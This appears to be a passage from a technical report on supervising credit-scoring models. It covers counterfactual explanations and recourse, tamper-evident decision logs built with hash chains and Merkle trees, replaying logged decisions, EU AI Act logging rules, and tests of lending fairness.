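In the toy credit model, the applicant who scored 11.9% had debts at 20% of income and one missed payment. The nearest point with a score of 10% has debts at 12.4% of income and 0.985 missed payments. The changes, −0.076 and −0.015, are in a ratio of five to one, as are the model's weights, 2.5 and 0.5. If the model also had an input for phone type and the nearest point had a different value for it, the supervisor would know that phone type affected the score. The number of queries needed to learn a linear model from its decisions alone grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

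Nobody can miss 0.985 of a payment, so this answer is useless to the applicant. The counterfactuals lenders would give applicants change as few inputs as possible, and they lack the property that the audit depends on. The two-fact model, for example, is linear, since it starts at 6% and adds 10 points for a missed payment and 5 for a listed postcode, but its inputs can only be yes or no. For the 1,950 applicants who have missed a payment and live outside the listed postcodes, the nearest counterfactual removes the missed payment and leaves the postcode unchanged. A supervisor who relied on one of these counterfactuals would wrongly conclude that postcode didn't matter.

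The result also fails for models with curved or broken boundaries, because the nearest stretch of boundary describes the model only near that applicant. Suppose phone type counted only for people who spend more than half their income on debts. A counterfactual for someone who spends 20% might never reveal this. For decision trees, Yadav and colleagues used a different explanation, the path that a file takes through the tree. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the size of the tree. But on a credit-default dataset, finding out whether a tree with 1,030 nodes used the customer's sex took 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing. For linear models, they also tried anchors, which are regions around a file where the decision stays the same. In the worst case, these were no more help than the decisions alone.

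All of this assumes that the firm answers truthfully. The single-query result is most relevant to lenders that still use logistic regression, whose models are linear in this sense. It gives a supervisor little help with a model built from many trees or a neural network.

### Paths to approval within twelve months

In the FinRegLab study's second task, participating companies had to find each of the 3,000 refused applicants a feasible path to approval within a year, ideally with no more than four changes. The researchers told the companies which inputs could change in a year, and in which direction. They also supplied figures on how much each input had changed over twelve months in the same people's earlier records, but did not say which inputs tend to change together.

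Two companies started from the inputs with the highest SHAP values and adjusted them by trial and error. One looked for a group of approved applicants whose situation seemed within reach, and moved the refused person's values toward that group's. The other two used automated searches, one of them a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most promising candidates. The results were:

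| Model | Average number of changes | Applicants approved, average tool | Applicants approved, best tool | Changes outside the range seen in real files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 100% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 100% | 32% |
| Many decision trees | 62 | 36% | 98% | 25% |
| Complex neural network | 137 | 27% | 73% | 43% |

The best tools' results overstate their usefulness to applicants. On the complex models, the best tool changed an average of 235 inputs for the trees and 538 for the neural network, too many for any applicant to use. The worst-performing tools made only four changes, but got 7% and 16% of applicants approved. On the logistic model, the best tool also needed only four changes, but 52% of those changes were larger than anyone in the data had managed in a year.

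One result from the models that some companies supplied was more encouraging. With an average of three changes per applicant, almost all within the range seen in real files, 31% of refused applicants reached approval. Searching for short, realistic paths to approval can therefore work on some models, although most refused applicants still didn't get one.

Different tools also gave the same person very different advice. Depending on the model, two tools' paths had no inputs in common for 62% to 88% of applicants. For about a third of applicants, a tool's path also included none of the four drivers that the same company had named for the refusal. A lender that wants to give both reasons and advice probably has to compute them separately.

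The study may have underestimated or overestimated how many feasible paths exist. Some inputs improve automatically when others do, which would make approval easier. But someone who pays off a credit card might take out a personal loan to do it, and the tools would have counted only the improvement. The sample also included people far above the 10% threshold, for whom a year was unlikely to be enough.

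In the perturbation test from the reason-code task, even with the best tool, improving the four drivers it had named as reasons brought approval to only 15% of the applicants the complex models had refused. Those drivers were not chosen for whether applicants could change them, so the 15% doesn't measure how many applicants have a realistic way to get approved.

### How long a counterfactual stays valid

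Within a year the lender may well retrain its model, and advice that was right for the old version can be wrong for the new one. Kostrzewa and Zięba measured how often this happens. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets, one of them a set of home-equity credit files from the scoring company FICO. They then made 200 changed versions of each network. Some had slightly altered weights, while others came from retraining on resampled data, from a new random starting point or with a different architecture. On the credit files, the results for some of the methods were:

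| Method | Counterfactuals still valid, average | Average change per input, in MADs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic search, with no protection | 52% | 0.44 |
| APΔS, which tests each candidate against small random changes to the weights | 95% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE, which tests it against 32 retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
| RobX, which moves it toward approved applicants with stable scores | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict setting | 100% | 1.37 |

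The basic search did little better than a coin toss. It stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, so a tiny shift in the model can put the applicant back on the wrong side. Retraining on resampled data can cause this even though it changed only 4.9% of ordinary decisions across the four datasets.

The invented lender's applicant has the same problem. Cutting her debts to 40% of income would give her 9.8%, but a retrained model might easily make that 10.3%. Cutting them to 30% would give her about 7.4% and a comfortable margin, but the cut would be three times as large. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) controls this trade-off with a single setting, the minimum average probability of approval that a counterfactual must reach across a group of models. A supervisor could ask a lender what margin it uses.

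APΔS seems to avoid the trade-off in some cases, since it needed smaller changes than the basic search and its counterfactuals remained valid far more often. On breast cancer data, however, 94% of its counterfactuals remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random starting point. A lender that calls its counterfactuals robust should say which kinds of model change it tested.

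Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, simulated populations whose circumstances followed a trend and found that recommendations failed more often when the trend was stronger. For example, while the applicant cuts her debts by five points, rising interest rates might add three back. The paper proposes a method that allows for such trends, but it needs a reasonable forecast of them.

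Advice based on a counterfactual can stop working if enough people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes that make someone better qualified from changes that only raise their score. In its example, a firm screens programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Good programmers tend to be active there, but anyone can fake activity with a tool that submits something every day. If the firm advises rejected applicants to be more active, many will fake it, the activity will stop predicting skill, and the next model will no longer use it.

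König and colleagues simulated this with several artificial populations and with data on college grades. In the college data, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the researchers refitted the model. The rate didn't fall in any of the settings when the advice targeted only real causes of success. The simulations always made the superficial change easier, so the drop is close to a worst case. Few lenders know what the real causes are, so few could give advice that targets them.

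A supervisor can check for both kinds of failure with records the lender should already have. It can run last year's counterfactuals through this year's model and count how many would still lead to approval. It can also compare the default rate of borrowers who got a loan after following the lender's advice with that of other borrowers with the same score. If the first group defaults more often, the advice was probably raising scores without making people better able to repay.

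## Signed decision logs and replay of past decisions

To check whether last year's counterfactuals still work, or how well a surrogate matched the model last quarter, a supervisor needs records of what the lender decided at the time. The lender keeps those records, so it can alter them. Signing and linking the entries makes later alterations detectable. If the entries hold enough detail, the supervisor can also rerun old decisions to check that the model produced them.

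### What an entry should contain

For the refused applicant with an 11% chance of default, a useful entry would look like this:

| Field | Her entry | What a supervisor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4,127 | Whether any entries are missing |
| Time | 14 August, 10:32:07 | Which model and rules should have applied |
| Input | Her full file, or its fingerprint | Whether the lender used the right facts |
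| Model version | Fingerprint of the weights and code | Whether the lender used the model it disclosed |
| Score | 11% | Whether a rerun gives the same score |
| Threshold | 10% | Whether the decision follows from the score |
| Decision | Refused | Approval rates and disparities |
| Reason codes | Debts too high for income; missed payments | Whether her letter gave the same reasons |
| Human override | None | Whether a loan officer changed the outcome |
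| Policy version | Fingerprint of the lending rules | Whether a fixed rule, such as one on bankruptcy, applied |

The lender should write each log entry when it makes the decision. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites compliance guidance that makes this point about AI agents. A lender that fills in the reasons months later may record what the model should have done instead of what it did.

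Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) searched an unstructured log for one safety check. The text search returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search by field returned only that entry.

Complete fields don't guarantee a useful record, though. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) found that an automatic format check detects missing fields but accepts a record with almost no content. Such a check would pass 2,200 refusals with the same reason, "short credit history," although a human reader would probably become suspicious.

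### Hashes, signatures and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a small change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

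The lender has to write every entry in one exact format, because a default probability written as 0.1 has a different fingerprint from the same probability written as 0.10. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this problem with an encoding that allows only one way to write each value.

The lender digitally signs an entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that entry. The supervisor must get the public key from a trustworthy source. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) never accepts a key just because it arrives with the log, since a forger could attach one too. A signature protects the log against outsiders, but the lender holds the private key and can sign a new version at any time.

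A commitment is a published fingerprint that ties its publisher to one exact version of a file without revealing the contents. On 1 July the lender could send its supervisor the fingerprint of its weights, code and threshold, and keep the files. If it produced the files in December, the supervisor could hash them and compare the result with the July fingerprint to check whether they were the same files.

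Hashing does not hide a value with few possibilities, as Beshane warns. Anyone who saw the hash of a count of missed payments could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. The usual remedy is to combine the value with a long random number before hashing, and to keep that number secret until it is time to reveal the value.

### Building a hash chain

A hash chain links each entry to the one before it. If *H* is the hash function, *e*₁ is the first entry and ‖ means "joined to", the lender computes

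*h*₁ = *H*(0 ‖ *e*₁)

*h*₂ = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *e*₂)

*h*₃ = *H*(*h*₂ ‖ *e*₃)

and so on to *h*₁₀₀₀₀, the head of the chain. The 0 is only a starting value.

If the lender later changes *e*₂ from "refused" to "approved", *h*₂ changes, which changes *h*₃ and every later value. A supervisor who already has the head can recompute the chain from the entries and see that the result no longer matches. Kao (2026) proves in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* that anyone who could build two different logs with the same head could also find two inputs with the same hash.

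In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) edited, reordered, deleted or inserted an entry in 2,000 trials, and the check caught every change. In the tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a hash chain alone missed changes to the last entry, because no later entry contained its hash.

The bigger weakness is that whoever controls the storage can change an entry and recompute the whole chain, as Nakrani acknowledges. At the speed he measured, rebuilding a chain of 10,000 entries would take about a quarter of a second. The chain is therefore useful only if someone outside the lender already holds a copy of the head, called an anchor.

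### Building a Merkle tree

To check one entry against the head of a chain, the supervisor needs all the later entries too, including those of people who have nothing to do with the inquiry. A Merkle tree avoids this. For a log with four entries, the lender:

1. hashes each entry, giving *a* = *H*(*e*₁), *b* = *H*(*e*₂), *c* = *H*(*e*₃) and *d* = *H*(*e*₄);
2. hashes them in pairs, giving *p* = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*) and *q* = *H*(*c* ‖ *d*);
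3. hashes the results together, giving the root, *H*(*p* ‖ *q*).

The supervisor keeps the root. To prove that *e*₃ is in the log, the lender gives her *e*₃ and two hashes, *d* and *p*. She computes *c* from *e*₃, then *q* from *c* and *d*, then the root from *p* and *q*. If the result matches the root she kept, *e*₃ was in the log when the lender sent that root. She does not see the contents of the other three entries.

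Each extra level doubles the number of entries a tree can hold and adds one hash to the proof. Thirteen levels hold 8,192 entries and fourteen hold 16,384, so proving that any one of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 entries is present takes at most 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. With a million entries, the proof would need 20 hashes.

When a level of the hash tree has an odd number of hashes, Beshane's system pairs the leftover hash with a copy of itself. As a result, a log with three entries has the same root as the same log with its last entry repeated. The system signs the number of entries along with the root so that the two logs can be told apart.

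Bindschaedler and colleagues combine the two structures. They build a tree for each batch of entries and chain the roots together:

*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

where *M*ₜ is the root of batch *t* and *R*ₜ is the value that the firm publishes. If someone removes a whole batch, the next published value no longer fits.

### What an anchored log proves

With an outside anchor, a supervisor can detect any change, removal or reordering of entries after the date of the anchor. *Record Sufficiency* cites practitioners' accounts of falsified records. In one case, staff changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards, which an anchored log would have exposed.

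But an intact log can still be incomplete. Suppose the invented lender never entered 100 of its 400 refusals in group A. Every hash and signature would be valid, yet the log would show 600 approvals among 900 applicants. That is an approval rate of 66.7%, so the disparity would appear to be 13.3 points instead of 20.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The paper also proves that signed entries and their anchor cannot show that an action didn't happen, because leaving the action out of the log changes neither. *Mandato* (2026), which describes a similar logging system, claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can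 be true only of decisions that reached the log.

An entry can also be false from the start. If the lender records the applicant's debts as 55% of income when they were 45%, the chain will preserve the wrong figure.

Finally, an accurate and complete log doesn't show that the decisions were right. The two-fact model's log would accurately record 200 refusals caused by postcode. *Record Sufficiency* argues that the log lets someone who wasn't there find a wrong decision by replaying it.

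### Closing the gaps with outside records

The simplest way to anchor the log is for the lender to send its supervisor the latest root every day. The invented lender, which handles about 109 applications a day, could still alter roughly one day's entries at any moment. An independent timestamping service can also anchor the log by signing the root together with the date. According to *Mandato*, EU rules presume that records sealed with a "qualified" timestamp are intact.

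Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their roots on a public blockchain, which also exposes a firm that shows different versions of its log to different people. They estimate that logging 100,000 entries, with each anchor covering 100, would cost $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They acknowledge that a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the firm and its auditor agree on one in advance. A lender and its supervisor can easily do that, so they probably don't need a blockchain.

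Sequence numbers help reveal missing entries if a single counter assigns them when applications arrive, before anyone knows the outcome. An application the customer withdraws should still get an entry. Beshane's system rejects a log with a gap in its numbers and stops working if it can't write an entry. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) calls this approach "fail-closed". But sequence numbers don't reveal an application that bypasses the counter, because it leaves no gap.

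The supervisor can look for decisions missing from the log by matching it against other records. Every loan on the lender's books should have an approval in the log, and every refusal letter should have a refusal. The letters matter more because refused applicants don't appear in the loan book. A dishonest lender could remove both a refusal from the log and its copy of the letter, so the better evidence is in records held by others, such as the mailing company's records or a credit bureau's list of the files the lender requested.

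Applicants can also hold evidence, because Beshane's system issues a signed receipt containing the entry's sequence number and fingerprint. If the lender later drops the entry, the receipt proves that it existed. Even occasional checking would help. If the lender dropped 100 entries and each affected applicant had a 2% chance of checking, the chance that at least one would notice is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. The lender would have to issue a receipt as soon as an application arrives, because otherwise it could withhold receipts from the people it planned to leave out of the log. *No Decision Without a Record* cites a draft internet standard for receipts that covers refusals as well as approvals.

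### Replaying past decisions

Replay applies the repeatability test, in which an old file goes through the same model version again, to the decisions in the log. It works only if the lender committed to the model before making the decisions. Otherwise it could train a new model afterwards that reproduced the same 10,000 decisions from more acceptable inputs. With the commitment in place, the supervisor:

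1. picks entries at random, after the lender has anchored the log;
2. checks that each one is in the log, using its Merkle proof;
3. hashes the model files and compares the result with the commitment;
4. runs the logged inputs through that model;
5. compares the scores and decisions, allowing for an agreed rounding error;
6. asks the lender to explain every mismatch.

A mismatch may have an innocent explanation that the log should show, such as a loan officer's override. It may also mean that the lender used a different model or that someone changed the score before it reached the log.

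If 1% of log entries fail to reproduce, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one failure. If only 0.1% fail, the chance falls to 26%, and the supervisor would need about 3,000 entries to get back to 95%. For an ordinary credit model there is little reason to sample, since a computer can rerun all 10,000 files quickly. Sampling makes sense for comparing the logged inputs with application forms and credit reports, which takes longer.

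That slower job is essential because a lender that refused someone for an improper reason could log false debts high enough to justify the refusal, and the replay would still match the logged decision. The supervisor also has to confirm that the lender ran the committed model during the replay, by watching the run or by using cryptographic proofs or secure hardware.

A less demanding check uses the entry alone. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, reproduced 10 out of 10 decisions from their records without rerunning the system. For each decision, it compared the top-ranked option that had passed the policy checks with the option the system had chosen. The lending equivalent is to check that a score of 11% and a threshold of 10% lead to a refusal. This catches clerical errors and unrecorded overrides, but does not show where the 11% came from. Even this check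 needs a fairly detailed record. Only two of the paper's six audit questions could be answered from ordinary logs that held just a request and a verdict, while all six could be answered from the fuller records.

### Replaying a language model's decisions

Replay is harder if the lender uses a language model to decide, because the output can vary between runs. Even if the lender turns off the random choice of words, small rounding differences between machines, or between busy and quiet periods on the same machine, can still occasionally change a word. For a replay to mean anything, the log needs:

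- the exact text the model received, including the lender's standing instructions;
- any documents or search results it used;
- the model version, and the software and type of hardware that ran it;
- the settings that control randomness, including the random seed if there is one;
- the full output, and the rule that turned it into a decision.

Bindschaedler and colleagues record fingerprints of retrieved documents and of the agent's code, but deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning. They point out that its form varies between providers, that it can expose private information, and that some providers' contracts may forbid logging it. A supervisor loses little, because the written reasoning does not reliably show what caused the decision.

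If a vendor runs the model, the lender may be unable to commit to the weights. It can log the vendor's version name, but it has to trust that the vendor didn't change the model under the same name. Once the vendor retires that version, nobody outside the vendor can replay the decisions.

Random variation also makes false entries harder to spot. Suppose that for every file the model gives its usual decision 98% of the time and the opposite one 2% of the time. A rerun of the same model would then differ from an accurate log on about 4% of files, or 12 in a sample of 300. If the lender had also falsified 1% of its entries, the supervisor would expect about 3 more mismatches, which is well within the normal variation. She could rerun each mismatched file 100 times. If the model never produces the logged decision, the entry is suspicious. If 40 of the reruns produce it, the applicant's outcome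 depended largely on chance, which is a separate consistency problem.

A lender could avoid much of this by using the language model only to extract facts from documents, and a conventional model to score them. The log would record the extracted facts, so the supervisor could replay the scoring exactly and check the facts against the documents.

### The cost of recent logging systems

Four systems described in 2026 give an idea of what this costs. A microsecond is a millionth of a second.

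| System | Time to record an entry | Other measurements | Limits that its designers state |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave (Nakrani) | 22 microseconds | Verifies 100,000 entries in 1.2 seconds | Assumes honest recording; has no outside anchor |
| Constant-size evidence structures (Kao) | 28 microseconds | 8 to 12 fields are often enough | Leaves out key management |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | 48 microseconds | 512 bytes per entry | Can't detect actions that bypass the recorder |
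| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | 142 microseconds, or 16,000 if it waits for the disk | Seals 100,000 entries in 0.1 seconds | Can't rule out a second version of the log or omitted requests; doesn't prove that the model ran |

The times aren't directly comparable because the systems do different amounts of work on different machines. Most of the test events were artificial, though Bindschaedler and colleagues included 38 from a real coding agent. Beshane's system evaluated one simple text-matching rule rather than an AI model.

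Kao's design makes every entry the same size by hashing each field to a fixed length. In a conventional log, an unusually long entry can reveal information, such as the presence of lengthy medical notes, even when its contents are hidden. Kao works for a company that has applied for patents on parts of the implementation.

Beshane's larger figure comes from waiting until the computer confirms that the entry is on disk. A system that replies sooner can send out a decision and then lose the entry in a crash. His receipts record whether the entry was safely stored. He rebuilt the system because the released prototype of an earlier version had not reproduced the performance he claimed for that version.

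For the hypothetical lender, 10,000 log entries would add less than three minutes of waiting over a quarter, even at 16,000 microseconds each. Most of the expense would probably come from matching the log against outside records and keeping old model versions working.

### The EU's logging duties and limits on keeping personal data

The EU AI Act requires logs, but its requirements fall well short of the entry described above. Under Article 12, high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out a minimum list of contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. It has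 no such list for credit models and doesn't mention signatures, hashes or replay.

Two other articles set how long firms must keep the logs. Article 19, as published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, covers providers, the firms that develop a system or have it developed. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the firms that use one. A lender that built its own model would be both. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions subject to EU governance rules must keep them as part of their financial services records. Article 21 requires providers to give an authority access to the logs on a reasoned request. For credit scoring, these duties start on 2 December 2027, according to the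 Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*.

Technical standards may eventually fill in some of the detail. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), a draft international standard, lists a timestamp, a source, an event code and the recorded data among the possible parts of a log entry, and says that logging can include checks for tampering. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard written for the Act, has clauses on retention, log protection and privacy. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that neither was final in June 2026.

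Data protection law, however, limits how long a firm may keep personal data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act confirm that the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, still applies. They also let firms use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but only if other parties can't access the data and the firm deletes it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A lender should therefore store such data separately from the main log.

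Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so personal data shouldn't be in it. The lender can store each applicant's file elsewhere and log a hash computed from the file and a random number. It can later delete the file and the random number, and the chain will still verify. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the files and destroy the keys instead. In their design, the lender has to destroy or replace the key for the whole batch, because anyone who holds it can work out the key to each file. They don't claim that this satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the country and on whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

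The supervisor has to replay an entry before its file is deleted, because afterwards the supervisor can prove only that the entry existed. If the invented lender kept files for only six months, it could start deleting those from the July-to-September quarter at the start of January. A supervisor who replayed the quarter by 31 December could test every decision, and would then need to keep only the results.

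## Testing fairness and consistency with the four artifacts

Once an examiner has replayed the quarter's log and checked it against outside records, she can test whether the decisions were fair. Suppose the invented lender runs the two-fact model, which starts at a 6% chance of default and adds 10 points for a missed payment and 5 for a listed postcode. The examiner doesn't know this. She has the log and the reason codes, she can ask the lender for surrogates and counterfactuals, and for now she also knows which group each applicant belongs to.

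### Approval rates by group

She starts by counting. The lender approved 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 7,200 of 9,000 in group B, a disparity of 20 points. That figure is exact for the quarter, because it covers every applicant. To say anything about how the lender treats the two groups in general, she has to allow for luck in who happened to apply. At 95% confidence,

margin of error = 1.96 × √[ *p*_A(1 − *p*_A) ÷ *n*_A + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B) ÷ *n*_B ]

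where *p* is a group's approval rate and *n* its number of applicants. Here the margin is 3.1 points, so the underlying disparity is probably between 17 and 23 points. Nearly all of the margin comes from the smaller group. With 100 applicants in group A instead of 1,000, it would be 9.6 points.

Chance can't explain a gap this large, but group A applicants might simply have been worse risks. To find out, the examiner splits the log by the fact most likely to matter:

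| | Group A approved | Group B approved |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 600 of 800 (75%) | 7,200 of 7,200 (100%) |
| Missed payment | 0 of 200 | 0 of 1,800 |

Payment records explain none of the gap, since a fifth of each group has missed a payment. The whole disparity is among people who have missed no payments. She would repeat the comparison for debts, income and the rest of the file, but after three or four splits the subgroups are too small to compare.

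### Matched pairs

Matching avoids the problem of small cells. The examiner looks for two real applicants, one from each group, whose files match on everything that should affect the decision, and compares their outcomes. The examiner cannot use the protected-trait flip test here because the lender's model has no group field to flip.

For each group A applicant, she finds someone in group B with the same payment record and similar income, debts and loan size. Then she does it again and also requires the two to share a postcode:

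| Outcome | Ignoring postcode | Matching on postcode too |
|---|---|---|
| Both approved | 600 | 600 |
| Both refused | 200 | 150 |
| Only the group B applicant approved | 200 | 0 |
| Only the group A applicant approved | 0 | 0 |
| No match found | 0 | 250 |

A few pairs will always get different decisions because the two applicants fall just either side of the threshold, but those differences should favour each group about equally often. All 200 of these favour group B, and a much smaller sample would have been enough to show the pattern. If she had read 50 pairs and found 10 with different decisions, the chance of all 10 favouring the same group by luck would be 1 in 512.

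Yet the lender passes the second version of the test perfectly. No group B applicant lives in the listed postcodes, so the 250 people from there drop out of the comparison, including everyone the postcode harmed. A lender could therefore truthfully report 100% agreement between matched pairs. The examiner should always ask how many people went unmatched and why, and she still has to judge whether postcode ought to count.

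Disagreements that remain after matching applicants on every input are more serious, because they mean that something outside the disclosed model affected the outcome, such as a different model version or a loan officer. Suppose officers had overridden the model to approve 40 of the 1,800 group B applicants with a missed payment, and none of the 200 in group A. At group B's rate, officers would have approved about four people in group A, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 1%. The innocent explanation would be that the 40 had something else in their favour, such as a letter from an employer, so the supervisor would read their files before drawing a conclusion.

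Pairs within a single group test consistency alone, since group membership can't explain a difference between them.

### The grounds for refusal in each group

The reason codes give her a first hint about postcode. If the lender states its reasons honestly, they come out like this:

| Reasons on the notice | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only | 150 | 1,800 |
| Area of residence only | 200 | 0 |
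| Both | 50 | 0 |

Among people who had missed a payment, a quarter of group A were also given "area of residence" as a reason for refusal, and nobody in group B was. This shows that area of residence contributed to refusals in group A but not in group B.

The examiner should rule out two ordinary explanations for a difference in reasons. The lender may have changed its list of phrases or its explanation software partway through the quarter, so the examiner should compare only refusals that went through the same version. Some differences will also appear by chance when the list of reasons is long. Across 20 independent comparisons at 95% confidence, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A count of 250 against zero is far too large a difference to attribute to chance.

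Reason codes are also limited because only refused applicants get them. Suppose the lender had given "short credit history" as the reason for refusing the 200. The codes alone would look unremarkable, but the log also covers approved applicants, so the examiner can look up everyone with an equally short history. If she found 900 such people in group B with clean payment records, all of them approved, a short history might still have counted against the 200, but it couldn't explain why the lender refused them and approved the 900.

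### The inputs behind the disparity

Next she asks for a targeted surrogate, built on the inputs that best predict an applicant's group. For a linear surrogate that matches each group's average score, the gap in average scores splits neatly into one piece per input:

gap in average score = Σ β*ₖ* × (average of input *k* in group A − average in group B)

The lender's scores average 9.25% in group A and 8.00% in group B, a gap of 1.25 percentage points. When the surrogate includes both missed payments and postcode, missed payments contribute 10 × (0.20 − 0.20) = 0 points to the gap and postcode contributes 5 × (0.25 − 0) = 1.25 points, which is all of it.

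The surrogate's postcode coefficient does not prove that the model itself uses postcode, and the surrogate's fidelity in each group limits how much of the approval gap it can explain. Supervisors can check whether changing the postcode changes the score by running a few queries or a counterfactual search with no features held fixed.

The lender will probably argue that people in those postcodes default more often. This is hard to check, because a lender that refuses everyone from an area collects no repayment records there. The examiner would need older loans, or credit bureau data on how the refused applicants repaid other lenders. If 26 of 400 earlier borrowers from those postcodes with clean records had defaulted, the default rate would be 6.5%, give or take 2.4 points, and the model's prediction of 11% would be hard to defend. Older loans are imperfect evidence, though, because the lender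 may have chosen those borrowers more carefully or lent to them in better times.

### How far each group is from approval

Counterfactuals let her compare what refused applicants in each group would need to change. The crudest measure is how far their scores exceed the 10% threshold. Every refused applicant in group B exceeds it by 6 points, while those in group A exceed it by an average of 4.1 points. Group A therefore looks closer to approval, and a careless reader could conclude that it is treated better.

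The average is lower because half of the refused applicants in group A have clean records and were refused because their postcode pushed them to 11%. If the lender holds postcode fixed in the search, removing the missed payment would get every refused applicant in group B approved, but only 150 of the 400 in group A. The other 250 could not be approved without moving house, and 50 of them would also need a clean payment record.

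A difference in distance between the two groups can come partly from how the lender measures distance. Before treating the difference as a finding, the examiner should check that the lender used the same scaling and list of fixed inputs for both groups, and that the difference remains under another reasonable scale.

### When nobody has recorded the applicant's group

Every test so far requires knowing who belongs to which group, and lenders often don't have that information. For most loans other than mortgages, Regulation B stops them from asking about race or national origin. The 2026 rule did not change the provisions on what a lender may ask, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC).

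The usual workaround is to infer the group from surname and address. The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, taken from census tables, and updates it with where the applicant lives:

P(A | name, area) = P(A | name) × P(area | A) ÷ [ P(A | name) × P(area | A) + P(B | name) × P(area | B) ]

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and the rest to group B, and a group A member is three times as likely as a group B member to live in her neighbourhood. The probability that she belongs to group A is (0.4 × 3) ÷ (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated within each group. It also works poorly for people who took a spouse's surname.

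An analyst then either labels everyone above some probability as group A or uses the probabilities as weights. With labels, and with errors that have nothing to do with the lender's decisions,

measured gap = true gap × (share of "A" labels that are right + share of "B" labels that are right − 1)

Randomly mislabeling people's groups makes a lender look fairer than it is. If the method wrongly labels 300 members of group A as B and 300 of group B as A, the invented lender's measured disparity shrinks from 20 points to 20 × (0.70 + 0.967 − 1) = 13.3 points.

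However, the errors may well be related to the decisions, because the method uses addresses and so does this lender's model:

| How the errors fall | People labelled A | Measured disparity |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 1,000 | 20 points |
| 300 in each direction, at random | 1,000 | 13.3 points |
| 300 in each direction, none of them in the listed postcodes | 1,000 | 20 points |
| Strict cut-off: finds all 250 people from the listed postcodes, but only 200 of the other 750 in group A, plus 50 people from group B | 500 | 40 points |

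The strict cut-off doubles the disparity because it selects the people the model refuses. An examiner who saw only the 40 points could not know this.

Weighting by probability avoids the cut-off, but it measures the gap between groups correctly only if group doesn't affect decisions among people with the same surname and address. If a lender treats a group A applicant worse than a group B neighbour who shares her surname, weighting understates the gap. This is the kind of discrimination US credit law most clearly still forbids.

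The best check is a sample of applicants whose group the examiner already knows, perhaps the lender's mortgage customers, though they may differ from personal-loan applicants. The examiner should also report the disparity under several cut-offs. Some lenders and trade groups asked the CFPB to confirm in the 2026 rule that they may still infer applicants' groups in this way to check their own compliance. The CFPB declined because it considered such guidance too detailed for a regulation.

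### Explaining a disparity and removing it

Real models are harder to fix than the two-fact model, where the obvious remedy for what the examiner found is to delete the postcode. The FinRegLab study tested this on its credit bureau data using two disparity measures that lenders commonly use.

The adverse impact ratio divides one group's approval rate by the other's, so the invented lender's is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. The standardised mean difference divides the gap in average scores by the standard deviation of the scores, which gives 1.25 ÷ 4.08 = 0.31. If the lender raised its threshold to 12%, both groups would have an 80% approval rate and the ratio would be 1, indicating no disparity, but the standardised difference would still be 0.31. Blattner and colleagues found that the ranking of their models depended on which measure they used.

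The companies in the study first listed the ten inputs that contributed most to each model's disparities. Four of the seven companies then recommended a fairer version of the models, and the research team added its own method. Two of these methods dropped the inputs most closely tied to the disparity, and another retrained the models after giving some training records more weight than others.

The remaining methods searched automatically. The research team's version put the disparity into the training objective itself, which amounts to minimising

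prediction error + λ × (size of the standardised mean difference)

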